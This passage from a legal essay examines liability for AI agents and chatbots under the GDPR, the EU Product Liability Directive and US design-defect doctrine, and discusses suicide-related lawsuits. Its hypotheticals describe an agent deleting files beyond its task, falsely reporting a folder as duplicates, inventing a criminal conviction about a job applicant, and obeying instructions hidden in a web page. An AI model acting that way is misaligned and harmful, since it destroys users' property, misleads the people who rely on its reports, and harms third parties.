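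The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, warns that an agent with access to someone's email can also process data about the people who write to that person, and that those people probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies have promised the DPC not to train models on private communications. The DPC is still assessing other issues with agents, and the statement does not mention accuracy.

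### The invented conviction and what the agent does with it

Job applicants are in much the same position as those email correspondents, because they send a CV to a firm with no reason to know that an agent will summarise it. When the agent adds a criminal conviction to one summary, the purpose test is easier to apply than to ChatGPT, because the firm processes the applicants' data to decide whom to hire. A conviction that never happened is inaccurate for that purpose on any reading of *Nowak* or *Deldits*.

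The firm can't use the plausible-text defence either, because as controller it did not ask for plausible text about the applicants, whatever the agent's maker intended the model to do. Whether the weights contain personal data doesn't matter, because the false conviction is now in a document on the firm's own computers. The firm can find it by searching for the applicant's name, which OpenAI could not do with its training data.

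An on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes is also less useful here than in a chatbot, because it helps only if somebody reads the answer and doubts it. The agent writes the summary, uses it to rank the applicant, and may send a rejection email, all before the manager looks at anything.

Correcting the summary may therefore not be enough. Suppose the applicant would have ranked 25th out of 400, but the false conviction moves them down to 180th, and the firm interviews the top 40. If the firm deletes the conviction but keeps the ranking, the applicant still gets no interview. To undo the error, the firm has to rank the applicant again and withdraw any rejection it has sent. If it has passed the summary to a recruitment agency or another company in its group, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell that recipient about the correction, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate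 effort.

The ranking itself is probably "inaccurate" too, and the firm would have to delete it, but this is less certain, and no court appears to have decided the point for an AI agent. The ranking is meant to assess this applicant, and the agent assessed somebody who doesn't exist. Similarly, if an institute mixed up two exam scripts, it would hardly be enough to swap the scripts back without changing the marks. The firm could argue that a ranking is an opinion, and that this one correctly records the agent's conclusion. *Nowak* gives this argument some support, since an examiner's comment is accurate if it records what the examiner thought.

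Proof should not be a great obstacle. *Deldits* allows a controller to ask for reasonable evidence, and an applicant could supply an official certificate showing no convictions. Even requiring a certificate seems excessive if the firm can't point to any source for the conviction, because Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies. The bigger obstacle is that the applicant may never learn what the summary contains. According to the CJEU in *Nowak*, the right of access exists partly so that people can check whether data about them are correct, but few rejected applicants think to use it.

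It would therefore be unreasonable for the firm to wait for complaints. It can require a source for each statement about an applicant, have a person check any serious negative claim before the agent uses it, and forbid the agent to record convictions at all. The last step would be wise in any case, because Article 10 of the GDPR lets most employers process data about criminal convictions only where the law specifically authorises it. None of these steps requires access to the model, and the burden on the firm is small compared with the harm to a person who loses a job because of an invented crime.

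The maker's responsibility is harder to establish. Christakis limits his analysis to services such as ChatGPT, where one company controls both the model and the chatbot, and notes that the position changes when other companies use the model. The maker of the office agent might process the applicants' data only on the firm's behalf, share control with the firm, or be a separate controller for its own purposes, such as training. If it acts only on the firm's behalf, the accuracy duty stays with the firm, which can't retrain the model and may not know how often it invents facts. The firm can ask for that information and for better safeguards in its contract. If the maker refuses and the agent keeps inventing convictions, the firm's only reasonable option left is to stop using it to summarise applications.

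## Defective software under the EU Product Liability Directive

The GDPR helps the applicant get the false conviction deleted, but people harmed by a defective product usually want compensation from its manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product.

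The new rules cover products first sold or otherwise supplied on the EU market, or put into use there, after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A directive works through national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt theirs. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

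An agent that went on sale in 2025 may later come under the new rules. Under Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a product counts as newly supplied when a software update or an AI system's own learning substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. An update that lets an agent delete files for the first time could well be a substantial modification.

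### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work. These limits exclude most of the harm that an office agent is likely to do.

| What happens | Compensation under the directive? |
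| --- | --- |
| An agent deletes family photographs from a home computer | Yes, for the cost of recovering them |
| An agent deletes the firm's folder | No |
| An agent deletes a self-employed translator's client files | No, because the translator uses them for work |
| An agent switches off the cooling fan and ruins a laptop used for work and at home | Yes, for the laptop |
| An applicant loses a job because of an invented conviction | No, because the loss is purely economic |
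| The same applicant develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly, if the applicant can prove the cause |

All the claims marked "yes" also require a defect. Even then, the home user may receive little compensation. If a specialist recovers the photographs for €300, the user can claim that cost. If a free backup exists, there is no material loss to compensate. If the photographs are permanently lost, their market value is probably close to zero, and the user can claim for their sentimental value only if national law allows it.

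The firm has no claim, because it is a company and because it used the files for work. The Directive treats mixed use oddly, since the laptop's owner can claim for the machine but not for a spreadsheet on it that served both the household and a small business. The European Parliament and Council say in Recital 22 that they excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sees "no good reason to discriminate against business interests" and expects national law to keep filling the gap. This criticism matters especially for agents, because the people who give them the most files to handle are at work.

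The rejected applicant can still seek compensation under the GDPR or sue under national negligence rules. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Products, services and components

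Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and Recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Services as such are not products, but the distinction is hard to draw for an agent that runs on its maker's servers, because the maker could argue that it performs office work for customers and doesn't sell them software.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is using the software, much as one would distinguish driving one's own car from taking a taxi. The institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, has four tests:

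- who chose this software for the job
- who decides when it runs
- who gives it commands or data
- who mainly checks the output.

The office agent's customer meets the first three tests. The fourth is less clear, because an agent may act before its user checks anything, and the maker may run its own monitoring on the server. The agent still looks much more like a car than a taxi, and the institute reaches the same result for companion chatbots. It regards its tests as tentative until the CJEU rules on the question.

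If the maker built the agent on another company's model, that model is a component of the agent. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the agent's design or to instructions from the agent's maker. For example, if a model without defects deletes the photographs because the agent's maker gave it unlimited access to the disk, only the agent's maker will probably have to pay.

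### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, whatever the particular victim expected. It also concerns safety and not usefulness, so an agent that produces a hopeless shortlist may be a bad purchase without being defective. (American courts use different tests, based on consumers' expectations or on the cost of a safer design.)

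Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, starting with how the product is presented. An advertisement for "any office task" encourages people to trust the agent with their files. A small-print warning that the agent may delete files would not undo that trust or make an unsafe agent safe. Under Recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". The manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

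A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recital's example is a machine operator who stops concentrating. A user who has approved 50 harmless requests from an agent and clicks "allow" on the 51st without reading it seems a close equivalent. Excluding certain uses may keep an agent out of the AI Act's high-risk class, but it protects the maker less under the Directive if the maker knows customers will ignore the exclusion.

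A product's ability to learn after sale also counts in assessing whether it is defective. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. This suits agents better than any rule that depends on finding a broken part. An agent that deletes photographs to meet a target for free disk space may be working exactly as its training shaped it, and its manufacturer could hardly argue in defence that nobody programmed the deletion.

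Agents do most of their work through other products, such as browsers, email accounts and cloud storage. When deciding whether an agent is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of those products on it, as well as cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Suppose a home user's agent deletes the user's photographs because of an instruction hidden in a web page. The stranger who wrote the instruction is to blame, but under Article 13 this does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the agent was defective. The user still has to show that the public is entitled to expect an agent to resist such an instruction, which should not be very hard when the agent's purpose includes reading strangers' web pages.

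Courts normally judge a product as it was when it went on sale, but a manufacturer that keeps control of the product is responsible for its safety until that control ends. Being able to supply updates counts as control. Wagner calls this principle "liability follows control" and argues that the manufacturer should bear the cost of wrong safety decisions because software shifts those decisions to it from the user. If an update causes an agent to delete data, the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when it went on sale. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer is also liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, if supplying it was within its control. A user who carelessly fails to install the update may receive less compensation.

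None of this sets a numerical threshold for defectiveness. The European Law Institute notes that a court can judge software by how it behaves, without inspecting the code or comparing it with a correct version. But it also points out that software errors are constant and largely unavoidable, whereas faults in traditional products are exceptions. Damage alone therefore doesn't prove a defect. Lawyers also disagree about whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits or the cost of making it safer, and only the CJEU can settle that.

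A better product or update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, so the home user can't win just by showing that next year's agent would have left the folder alone.

### A wrong health tip and a wrong answer

On 31 December 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper's own characteristics, and the newspaper was only its medium. The publisher was therefore not strictly liable, although it might still be liable for negligence.

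Under Recital 13 of the new directive, information is also not a product, so the rules do not apply to the contents of media files or e-books. The maker of a chatbot that recommends applying horseradish to the skin for three hours could argue that its software worked and only displayed text, leaving the reader to decide what to do with it.

The argument has some force. People have always published bad advice, and strict liability for every false sentence could make it very expensive to offer a system that answers questions. Software can also produce false output without being unsafe, for example when an agent misnames the capital of Australia.

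But the comparison with a newspaper overlooks where the advice came from. A columnist wrote the horseradish tip, and the newspaper would have printed a correct one just as well. A chatbot composes its answer, so the error arises from the operation of the product itself. The European Law Institute draws the line here, with three versions of the same story in which a recipe says eight hours instead of eight minutes:

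- A platform's AI system shows a user another person's post with the mistake in it. The system only displays information, and *Krone* protects the platform.
- The system writes the recipe itself from several sources. The error comes from its own functioning, and the platform can be liable as its manufacturer.
- The system finds many correct posts but shows only the wrong one, because training has taught it to prefer long treatments. It wrote nothing, but its selection caused the injury, and *Krone* does not apply.

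*Unsettled Law* (2024) raises a related doubt about American law, where judges have considered whether a book is legible but not whether it is accurate. Unlike a book, a model can adapt its answer to the person asking. A user is more likely to act on an answer that takes account of their age, symptoms and medicines than on a newspaper column.

The institute's reading seems better because it gives effect to both the inclusion of AI systems and the exclusion of information. That reading will be awkward to apply to an agent that searches the web, since one answer may quote one page, paraphrase another and ignore a third. The maker's liability could then depend on which of these steps produced the word "hours". A court may also find that the answer did not cause the injury, because a person read it and chose to act.

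Those difficulties mostly disappear when the agent acts. If it switches on a heating pad for three hours instead of three minutes and burns somebody, the product has caused the injury without anyone relying on information. Likewise, the software itself deleted the photographs, and Recital 20 gives "digital files deleted from a hard drive" as an example of the damage that the directive covers. It makes no difference if the agent first produced a false statement, such as that the folder was a duplicate, because that conclusion was a step inside the product, like a faulty sensor reading in a car.

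Human approval makes the case harder again. Suppose the agent wrongly reports that the folder contains only duplicates and asks permission to delete it, and the user believes the report and agrees. Because the deletion now depends on a false statement that the user believed, the maker could rely on *Krone*, or argue that the user should have checked the folder. Neither argument is very persuasive if the agent both generated the statement and carried out the deletion, and if people use agents largely to avoid opening every folder themselves. A confirmation request is still a good safeguard, and the maker may cite it as evidence that the agent was reasonably safe.

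### When a known failure rate makes every copy defective

Makers often know roughly how frequently their agents fail. The closest precedent is *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015), in which a manufacturer had found that some of its pacemakers and defibrillators might fail. Surgeons replaced devices that nobody had shown to be faulty, and health insurers asked the manufacturer to pay. The CJEU ruled that if products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. The court's reason, quoted in *Don't skip a beat*, was the "abnormal potential for damage" of such products.

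The pacemaker ruling is less necessary for software, because every copy of a version is identical. In that case, the Court had to decide whether a fault in some devices meant that one patient's device was defective. If an agent's design makes it prone to delete files, every copy has the same design, and the open question is whether that tendency is "abnormal".

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in one job out of 10,000. A person who gives it ten jobs a day gives it 3,650 a year, so the chance of at least one wrongful deletion in that year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%. At a rate of one in a million, the chance would be about 0.4%. A court would probably find the first agent defective for users who store their only copies of files with it, and might well decide that the second is not. The maker's knowledge of the error rate would not by itself justify either conclusion. If it did,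 makers could avoid liability by not measuring the rate, and the most careful companies would be worst off.

There are reasons to read the judgment narrowly. A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices* describes it as extending liability for implantable devices, whose failure can kill. Recital 30 now keeps the rule for products with an especially high risk of causing damage to people, and again uses life-sustaining medical devices as the example. A false sentence in a meeting note is far from that level of risk, though an agent that controls an insulin pump would be much closer to it.

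*Boston Scientific* also doesn't help users whose files are still intact. The manufacturer had to pay for replacement surgery where it was necessary to restore safety, because an operation is a personal injury. A worried user who uninstalls an agent loses only the price of the product, which the directive does not cover. DAC Beachcroft recounts that one patient had a defibrillator replaced although the manufacturer had recommended only deactivating a magnetic switch. Removing an agent's permission to delete files would be a similar precaution and would cost the user nothing.

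### Presumptions of defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A home user whose agent deleted their photographs can show that the photographs are gone but can't see why the agent deleted them. Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This might include the agent's logs, test results and reports of similar deletions. The manufacturer may also have to compile documents for the purpose. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

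Courts also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. The standard example is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes the user's photographs when asked to write a letter to the landlord is a comparable case. If the user had asked it to free some disk space, the malfunction would be much less obvious, because that task involves deleting files. The European Law Institute observes that this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. For an open-ended agent, a list of forbidden actions would provide that idea more easily than a definition of good work.

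A further presumption covers technically complex cases. It applies if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The Directive names machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

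Article 10(2)(b) connects the directive with the AI Act. Under it, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory European or national safety rule "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". No court has considered whether a breach of Article 15 of the AI Act, the duty of accuracy and robustness, is enough, because the directive does not yet apply.

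Article 15 of the AI Act is mandatory for high-risk systems, and it can naturally be read as a safety requirement because the Act is product legislation that aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 46 of the directive extends the presumption of defectiveness to products that lack the means to log their operation as EU law requires, and the AI Act requires such logging for high-risk systems. If a lack of logging triggers the presumption, a lack of robustness probably should too.

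Article 15 of the AI Act seems to qualify as a safety requirement in some uses and not in others. A maker could argue that accuracy concerns performance rather than safety, and this is true of some breaches. If a recruitment agent overlooks good candidates, it harms their prospects but endangers nobody. For a system that sorts emergency calls, which the Act also classes as high-risk, accuracy is plainly a safety matter. The Directive's wording about the damage suffered allows courts to make this distinction.

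Those words also mean that the rule will seldom apply to the office agent. Its maker owes the accuracy duty because customers may use the agent for recruitment, where the main risks are discrimination and lost work. The directive compensates for neither on its own. It does cover the home user's damage, but protecting family photographs is probably not why legislators required recruitment tools to be robust. The user could argue that Article 15 covers the whole system and that property is a fundamental right in the EU, but a court would have to read "intended" very broadly to accept this.

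The claimant must also prove the breach. Without a published threshold, they have to argue about what level of accuracy or robustness was "appropriate" before the presumption of defect can help them, and a maker that followed a harmonised standard can rely on a presumption of conformity. A market surveillance authority's decision would be useful evidence, though under Recital 34 an authority's intervention does not alone create a presumption of defect. Article 15 also imposes no duty on the maker of an office agent until December 2027.

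So a breach of Article 15 should trigger the presumption when inaccuracy or weak robustness in a high-risk system causes the kind of injury the requirement is meant to prevent. The claimant may not need the presumption then, because Article 7 already defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires. For the deleted photographs, disclosure and the rule on obvious malfunctions are more promising.

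### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company itself knew. This test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a maker that can still update its agent must keep up with research after the sale.

The defence may help with a new kind of failure. It is weak against claims about invented facts, unwanted deletions and hidden instructions, which researchers and companies have described many times. The defence depends on whether the defect itself was discoverable. If testers knew that the agent sometimes deleted files without permission, the defect was known, even if users can phrase requests in so many ways that nobody could have predicted which folder it would delete next.

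The defence also does not cover a known defect that nobody can repair, and hallucination may be such a defect. The maker would have to argue instead that the public is not entitled to expect an agent free of it, which is again a question under Article 7. That argument is weaker when a simple precaution, such as moving deleted files to a recycle bin for 30 days, would have prevented the damage.

Article 18 also allows member states to restrict the defence. They can keep existing rules that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, or introduce such rules for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. An agent's manufacturer could therefore have the defence in one country but not in another.

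## Design defects in American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law made by judges. A claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to meet one of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the cost of a safer design. The same agent can be defective under one test but not the other.

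### Where the two tests came from

California's Supreme Court adopted the tests as alternatives in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load shifted. He jumped out, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising outriggers and a seat belt, among other things.

The court gave the claimant two ways to prove that the loader's design was defective. He could show that the loader was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Or he could show that the design caused his injury, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In weighing the two, juries were to consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what drawbacks it would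 have. Most states leave the burden of proof on the claimant throughout.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. A wheel of Soule's car had broken loose in a collision and pushed the floor into her ankles. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while stopped at a traffic light, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a crash at a particular angle, so a jury has to weigh the design's risks and benefits with the help of experts.

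The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, published its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in 1998. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant generally has to identify that alternative. Florida's Supreme Court rejected this approach in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectations test. Two of the most useful cases for AI come from federal courts in Florida.

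### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Both tests apply only to products. The leading decision on whether chatbots count as products is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character A.I. is an app in which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to the complaint, he became addicted within months and came to believe that one character, based on *Game of Thrones*, was real. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

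The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, so the judge made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

The company argued that its app was a service. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and information as products, and the judge cited earlier decisions that had rejected product liability claims over the content of a video game and of *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But other courts had distinguished an app from what it communicates. In a case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, a Florida court treated the app as a product because the claimant blamed its design for distracting a driver.

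Garcia's complaint objected to the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. It also objected to the app's design, alleging that the app did not check users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Judge Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

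The distinction between a chatbot's design and what it writes is sensible but hard to maintain. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but the same could be said of anything a chatbot writes, so a lawyer can recast almost any complaint about its words as a complaint about its design. The distinction works best for features that have little to do with any particular message, such as an age check.

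The defendants also relied on the First Amendment. Judge Conway let them assert their users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds for decades. That criticism has some force, since the output consists of sentences that people read for their meaning. It would matter less for an agent that deletes a folder, because the deletion is hard to describe as expression.

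The negligence claim survived too. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others and can control it owes a duty to take precautions. The judge found that releasing the app could create such a duty. This part of the ruling may be just as useful to later claimants, because it does not depend on whether software is a product.

Google remained a defendant, partly because of allegations that it helped build the underlying model and that integrating the model made the app defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, considers what this could mean for any company that supplies a model for somebody else's app. If the maker of the office agent bought its model from another company, that company may therefore be a possible defendant too.

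In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and no appeal court reviewed it. No jury decided whether the app was defective. The Chambers guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as part of a wider move, which began with social media, towards judging digital products by their design.

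### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In an unusually specific design argument, they also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing in the product ended the conversations or alerted anyone. A claimant who can show that the company already had a warning signal has much of what is needed to identify a safer design.

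OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death, arguing that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Product liability law weakens the second argument, because a design must also be reasonably safe under foreseeable misuse. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

More suits followed in 2026. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

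Two other cases are closer to the subject of accuracy, because the claimants say that ChatGPT gave them or their relatives bad medical advice:

- Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* concerns a man who says that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.
- Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman for whom ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

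Neither appears to have produced a ruling on design yet. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, a dangerous schedule seems to be information, which is not a product. The parents would have a stronger claim if they argued that the app lacked a feature, such as a rule that the chatbot refuse to plan withdrawal from a drug that was keeping someone alive. A court would then have to decide whether such a rule is part of the app's design or just another way of regulating what the chatbot writes.

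### How marketing shapes expectations

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) is the best American example of how a company's promises can affect what people expect from an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

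A federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla had a reasonable defence, because its manual told drivers to stay attentive and McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. But the jury also heard about the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public claims for the system, which could lead an ordinary buyer to think the car would cope if the driver looked away. The claimants added that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

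The verdict doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to the marketing, and they considered inadequate warnings as well as design. Even so, the case closely resembles that of an agent advertised for "any office task". In America, as in Europe, a warning in the manual may not undo the impression the slogan gives. The claimants also proposed restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, and an agent's maker could similarly block tasks it has not tested.

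### What users expect of a product that does everything

Autopilot was built for driving, and most adults know roughly what driving safely involves. An open-ended agent has no single task, so a manager who has used one for months to write emails may have no idea how well it ranks job applicants. Under *Soule*, a court could conclude that everyday experience supplies no standard for judging the agent's design and apply the risk-utility test instead.

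That seems right for the bad shortlist, because nobody has a settled expectation about how many of 40 suitable applicants an agent should find. The deleted folder is different, because someone who asks for a shortlist does not expect to lose unrelated files. A jury needs no expert to decide that, just as it needs none for the car exploding at a traffic light.

The consumer expectations test may or may not apply when an agent follows a hidden instruction. Users share a simple expectation that an agent will take orders from them and not from strangers, but few have relevant experience if the dispute is about how reliably a language model can separate text from commands. Lawyers on each side will describe the failure in whichever of these ways helps their case.

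With the invented conviction, the consumer expectations test can work against the people it is supposed to protect. Most users have heard that AI models make things up, so a maker could argue that its agent is as unreliable as everybody expects and therefore not defective. This argument gets stronger as products across the industry fail more often. The applicant also never chose the agent and may have no expectations of it. Florida allows foreseeable bystanders to bring strict liability claims, as the *Garcia* ruling mentions, but that doesn't settle whose expectations count.

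(Strict liability usually covers physical injury and damaged property, not a lost job. It is also unsettled whether deleted data count as damaged property. Both the applicant and the firm might therefore fail under either test, however bad the design was.)

### The cost of asking before deleting

The risk-utility test avoids much of this trouble because it requires a safer design that was available when the product was sold, not a definition of good office work. A court can compare the agent as sold with the same agent plus one safeguard, so it doesn't have to add up the benefits of everything the agent can do.

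Suppose an agent makes 10,000 permanent file deletions across all its customers without asking for confirmation, and five of them are wrong. Each wrong deletion costs the owner $400 on average, so the total loss is $2,000. Answering a confirmation request would take a user six seconds, which at $30 an hour costs 5 cents, or $500 for all 10,000 deletions. If users noticed 70% of the wrong deletions when asked, confirmation would prevent $1,400 of losses. That is more than the $500 it would cost, so an agent without it looks defective.

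The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, each row changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption changed | Harm prevented | Cost of asking | Worth it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1,400 | $500 | Yes |
| Users notice only 20% of wrong deletions | $400 | $500 | No |
| The agent is wrong once in 20,000 deletions | $140 | $500 | No |
| Each request costs 20 cents because work stops until somebody answers | $1,400 | $2,000 | No |
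| The agent asks only about the 1,000 files it did not create itself | $1,400 | $50 | Yes |
| A recycle bin already recovers 90% of the losses | $140 | $500 | No |

(The fifth row assumes that all the wrong deletions are among those 1,000 files.)

The second row describes the most realistic worry, since many users will approve requests without reading them. Asking only about files the agent didn't create reduces the burden by nine-tenths and should also keep users more alert.

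The last row shows why the claimant's choice of alternative matters. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days would prevent $1,800 of harm, and the storage might cost only a few dollars, so a claimant should propose that instead of a confirmation step. A maker that has fitted a recycle bin has a good answer to a claimant who says the agent should also have asked for confirmation. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending 360 rejection emails, a recycle bin is useless and a confirmation request is worth much more.

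The burden of proof can decide the case when nobody knows the true figures. In the original example, asking is worthwhile if users notice more than 25% of wrong deletions. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the maker loses in California, because *Barker* requires the maker to justify its design, while the claimant loses in a state that follows the *Restatement*. Makers are far more likely to have the data, which is a good reason to prefer California's rule.

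The method works for deletion because there is an obvious safeguard whose cost can be estimated, but it is harder to apply to the other errors. For a poor shortlist, the claimant might have to argue that the maker should have trained a better model, which does not identify a specific alternative design. For the invented conviction, the claimant could propose that the agent link each statement about a person to a source. That is specific enough to test, but an expert would still have to show how many false statements it blocks and how many true ones.

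### Random failures and the case for negligence

A language model can give different responses to the same request. Kannegieter's *Nondeterministic Torts* takes its title from this property. Gardhouse and colleagues list it among several recent works on liability for agents, along with Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability*.

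Randomness makes causation hard to prove. Suppose a confirmation step would let users catch 40% of wrong deletions, preventing $800 of harm for $500. Leaving it out is then a design defect. But a claimant normally has to prove that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented this particular loss, and the chance is only 40%. If courts relied on the average alone, every claimant would lose and the maker would have no reason to fix the defect. Claimants can overcome this by showing that they personally read such requests, or that the folder's name would have alarmed anyone. That kind of evidence isn't available when the user was not involved at all, as with a filter that catches 40% of hidden instructions.

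Randomness also bears on an older dispute about whether companies should pay only when they were careless. In negligence, the court examines the company's conduct, such as how it tested the agent and what it did about reported failures, while in strict liability it examines the product. For design defects, the two differ less than their names imply, because courts applying the risk-utility test already consider whether a reasonable precaution was missing. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss, which are much the same quantities as in the table above.

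There is still a good case for negligence. Negligence reaches both the company that made the agent and the firm that gave it access to every folder. It doesn't require courts to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its answers are information. It rewards testing, since a maker that looks for failures and responds sensibly can defend itself even if some errors remain. Strict liability for every wrong output could drive developers away from medical and legal questions, where losses are large.

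The case for strict liability rests on the errors that reasonable precautions don't prevent. In the first version of the example, the confirmation step prevents $1,400 of harm and leaves $600. Under negligence, the users bear that $600 because the maker has done what was reasonable. If the maker had to pay it, it would have a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of, and to consider whether the agent should be deleting files at all. Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence encourages care but does little to limit how much people engage in risky activities. Strict liability also spares the injured person from having to prove what went wrong inside the maker's company.

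Negligence seems the better rule for an ordinary wrong answer, because the user can often check the answer and the line between a bad answer and a merely unhelpful one is vague. The argument for strict liability is stronger when an agent acts on its own against somebody who never agreed to use it. That person can't check anything, refuse the product or negotiate a better contract.

### Liability bills in Congress

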